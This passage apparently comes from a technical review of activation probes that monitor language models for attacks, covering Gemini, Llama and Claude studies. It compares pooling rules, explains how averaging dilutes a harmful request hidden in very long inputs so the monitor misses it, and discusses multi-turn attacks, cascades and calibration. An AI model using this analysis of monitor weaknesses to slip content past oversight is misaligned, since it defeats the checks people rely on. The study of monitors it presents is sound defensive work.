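| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 8% | 99% | 63% | 6.2% |
| Linear, rolling maximum | 14% | 75% | 1.7% | 5% | 8.6% |
| MLP, attention | 0.0% | 3% | 88% | 36% | 3.5% |
| MLP, trained with attention, used with a maximum | 44% | 70% | 0.0% | 3% | 21.9% |
| MLP, rolling-window attention (selected) | 1.2% | 11% | 3.0% | 26% | 2.6% |
| MLP, attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 5% | 1.3% | 29% | 2.4% |
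| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2.0% |

In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of a missed attack, which has two and a half times the weight of a false alarm on a benign security question. The weighted error also covers test sets that are not in the table.

The separate rates are a better guide than these totals. Applying the stated weights to all the published rates gives about 4% for the selected probe and 12% for the mean linear probe, instead of 2.6% and 6.2%. This calculation also puts the linear probe with the rolling maximum, at about 8%, ahead of the mean linear probe. The selected probe beats both linear probes with either calculation.

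### Why averaging loses a short request

Suppose the k tokens of a harmful request each score s and all other tokens score −b. The average over n tokens is then

−b + (k/n)(s + b)

Suppose a probe scores each token of a 100-token harmful request 10 and every other token −1, and the monitor flags an input if its average score is above zero. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 4.5, which is above the threshold. In a 900,000-token input, it is −0.9988, compared with −1 if the request were absent. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the average scores of two harmless codebases will usually differ by far more than 0.0012. The probe still scores every token of the request correctly, but the request barely changes the average over so many tokens.

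Attention pooling only delays this problem until inputs are longer. If the probe gives each token of the request 20 times the weight of any other token, the request gets 95% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.2% in the long input. To reach half the total in the long input, each request token would need about 9,000 times the weight of the others. A probe can do well on short prompts without learning so large a ratio. Training on long inputs favors larger ratios, which would explain why it cut the attention probe's misses from 88% to 1.3%.

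A maximum has the opposite weakness. If each benign token has a small chance p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a benign input of n tokens triggers a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a one in ten million chance of error on each token, and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one error is 0.002% for 200 tokens and 8.6% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent in practice, but longer inputs still give a probe more chances to be wrong.

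Length is less likely to explain the false alarms on benign security conversations. These conversations probably contain sentences that look like part of an attack on their own, and taking the maximum leaves out any context that explains them.

Averaging within a window before taking the maximum removes isolated errors. If one token scores 10 and its neighbours score −1, a plain ten-token average peaks at 0.1, while ten consecutive tokens scoring 10 raise it to 10. The linear probe's running average smooths much less because the newest token counts for half, so the same isolated token raises it from −1 to 4.5.

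### Pooling compared with linearity

On long inputs, changing the pooling method affected linear and MLP probes similarly. Replacing mean pooling with a rolling maximum cut the linear probe's misses from 99% to 1.7% but raised its false alarms from 0.5% to 14%. Replacing attention pooling with a maximum cut the MLP probe's misses from 88% to zero but raised its false alarms from zero to 44%. The MLP probe had both kinds of failure too, so the difficulty with long inputs comes mainly from pooling.

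An automated search produced a similar design. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 variants of the attention probe using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Both variants they tested further took maxima over tokens.

It is less clear whether an MLP helps once the pooling is right. The selected probe did much better than the linear probe with a rolling maximum, but it differed in more than having an MLP. It also learned attention weights, averaged over more tokens, and used its pooling rule during training, whereas the linear probe was trained with a mean and switched to the maximum afterwards. The published table doesn't isolate the MLP's effect because it includes no linear probe with the selected probe's pooling.

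The linear probes were probably also poorly fitted. Kramár and colleagues tested the same probe designs on 12 public datasets, using Gemma-2 9B and no distribution shift. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.975 for their attention probe. Logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 0.944 in an earlier study of the same datasets. By that measure, about four-fifths of the linear probe's deficit came from something other than linearity. They blame training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes.

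On those public datasets, the attention probe slightly outperformed the variants that took a maximum (0.975 against 0.969). A team that chose a pooling rule from these results alone would have picked a design that misses 88% of attacks in long inputs.

### When the evidence is spread through the text

Averaging works well when evidence for the concept is spread across the whole input. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training data were short texts written by GPT-4o. The test data came from six other collections, most of them written by people, and included medical notes and multi-turn conversations.

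All of their probes scored each token linearly and differed only in how they pooled the scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of pooling, unlike the Gemini test.

| Pooling | How it combines the token scores | Result on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Average with separately learned weights | Among the best |
| Softmax | Average that gives high scores more weight | Among the best |
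| Mean | Plain average | Among the best |
| Maximum | Highest single score | Near the best only on medical dialogues |
| Rolling maximum | Highest average over 40 tokens | Near the best only on medical dialogues |
| Last token | Final score only | Consistently poor |

The best probe designs all used every token. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a situation is high-stakes usually depends on the whole conversation, except in the medical dialogues, where a few words were enough to tell. With few training examples, the plain average did best because it has no weights to learn.

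Individual words could still cause the attention probe to misclassify inputs. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) also found that no pooling rule was always best. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best rule depended on the data and on whether the target was deception, high stakes or sycophancy.

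McKenzie's probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on the new datasets, about as good as fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000. A probe this accurate is useful for selecting conversations for closer inspection, but not for blocking them without a further check.

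### A linear probe trained for its pooling rule

Anthropic's work with Claude is the best evidence that a linear probe with local pooling can work well. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while Claude was still writing its answer. The probe used the activations of all layers together, and its scores were averaged over 16 consecutive tokens to give a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each position t.

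The labels applied to whole exchanges, which causes a problem for a monitor that has to judge partial ones. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph and only later diverge. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph, since half of the exchanges containing it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead minimised

Σₜ wₜ · loss(y, z̄ₜ), with wₜ proportional to exp(z̄ₜ)

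where y is the label of the exchange. If the opening scores −5 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage counts about 3,000 times as much. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A single high score in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal, as it should, because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

The researchers trained the probe on synthetic exchanges and tested it on about 7,000 written by hired testers, none of whom had contributed to the training data. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe missed fewer harmful exchanges than one language model fine-tuned for the task and nearly matched a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The smoothing and the weighted loss each improved the probe on their own, and it did best with both. Using fewer layers made it worse. However, the probe flagged benign scientific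 questions more often than the language models did.

This probe seems to have avoided most of the false alarms that affected Gemini's linear probe with a rolling maximum, probably in part because it was trained with smoothed scores rather than given a new pooling rule afterward. It also averaged over more tokens and had access to every layer. But the tests differ too much for a direct comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, far shorter than Gemini's long inputs. They also compared the probe only with separate language models, so their results show that linear probes can do well, but not that they beat MLP probes.

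### Training data and second opinions

More varied training data is the most direct remedy for a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation takes both varied data and a suitable design, but their table isolates the effect of only one addition, training on long inputs. This worked about as well as training the rolling-window probe on short prompts alone, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory.

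Neither remedy fixed the problem with multi-turn attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of them, compared with 9% of short attacks. A shortage of data may explain the gap, since training included only 41 multi-turn examples. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which needed no training for the task, also missed more multi-turn attacks (14%) than short ones (9%).

A few examples from the new setting can help considerably. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 labelled conversations from the test collections improved their probes. With more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data still helped even with 256 real examples.

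Another remedy is to pass uncertain cases to a language model. In the Gemini test, inputs with very low probe scores counted as benign, those with very high scores counted as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the rest. Sending Flash about 8% of inputs gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. McKenzie and colleagues matched the performance of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B while sending it only 40% of the conversations.

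The right range of scores for passing conversations on depends on how many of them are high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the conversations with scores closest to the median, which works on their test sets because half of those conversations are high-stakes. Few conversations in live traffic are high-stakes, so the median one is plainly harmless and the uncertain ones score much higher.

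Combining monitors also helps because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a language model were less correlated than scores from two language models, and that averaging the probe's and language model's scores missed fewer harmful exchanges than using either alone. They ran a system combining the two alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on live traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a language model, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the cases passed on. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a language model on everything. At that flag rate, the system rarely interrupts users, but the rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges it misses.

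A second monitor can't correct the probe's errors on inputs that the probe doesn't pass on, which is the weakness of this arrangement. If averaging dilutes an attack's score to −0.9988, the probe would classify the attack as benign with high confidence and not pass it on.

OpenAI also uses activation probes to monitor its own models internally. They are the lowest layer of the system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), below a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, and human responders.

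Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, a different technique from linear probing. Its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team still considers monitoring activations increasingly urgent, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. None of the monitors described here is secure against people who deliberately try to evade it.

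### Testing and recalibration

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A team can still test a probe for the known failures before relying on it. It can build long inputs as the Gemini test did, by placing a labelled request inside harmless text, so that nobody has to read and label 900,000 tokens. It can then vary the length of the input and the position of the request to find where detection starts to fail. For conversations, the team needs benign examples that resemble attacks as well as real attacks, because a probe with a rolling maximum would look excellent if the team measured only misses.

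These tests need enough examples to measure the error rates that matter. The attention probe flagged none of 812 benign long inputs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms. The published percentages for benign security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which implies that there were only 61 conversations. The selected probe therefore flagged 7 of them (11%), and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The linear probe with a rolling maximum flagged 46 (75%), so the difference between the two probes is real even in so small a sample.

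Validation data should also include the shifts. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of a probe that differed only in their random starting weights. The version they chose using short prompts often did much worse on the test data than the best of the 100. Mahalanobis similarity can't replace such validation data, because calculating it requires the same labels.

Recalibration helps only if the probe still ranks inputs correctly. Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison but gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, which favours higher thresholds.

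| Linear probe | Measure | Original weighting | Misses count less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling maximum | Benign long inputs flagged | 14% | 4% |
| Rolling maximum | Attacks in long inputs missed | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Rolling maximum | Benign security conversations flagged | 75% | 67% |
| Mean | Attacks in long inputs missed | 99% | 100% |

On long inputs, the probe with the rolling maximum ranked most attacks above most benign inputs, but its threshold was too low. A higher threshold removed over two-thirds of the false alarms and raised the miss rate by about three percentage points. It helped little with the security conversations, which the probe still confused with attacks. To fix that, the team would need different training data or pooling, or a language model to review the alarms.

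A probe that takes a maximum over tokens may also need a separate threshold for each range of input lengths. If errors on different tokens are independent, keeping false alarms at 1% requires a per-token error rate of about one in 20,000 for 200-token prompts and one in 90 million for 900,000-token prompts. A team can set these thresholds using stored benign traffic and reset them the same way after each model update. It should then rerun the labelled attacks, because it can't measure how many attacks the new thresholds miss from benign traffic alone.

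Reviewing a random sample of live inputs that the probe scored as benign is a useful further check, but it will rarely reveal that the probe misses rare attacks. If one long input in 10,000 contained an attack and the probe missed them all, a review of 1,000 long inputs scored as benign would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Testing the probe on 100 planted attacks would reveal this failure immediately.
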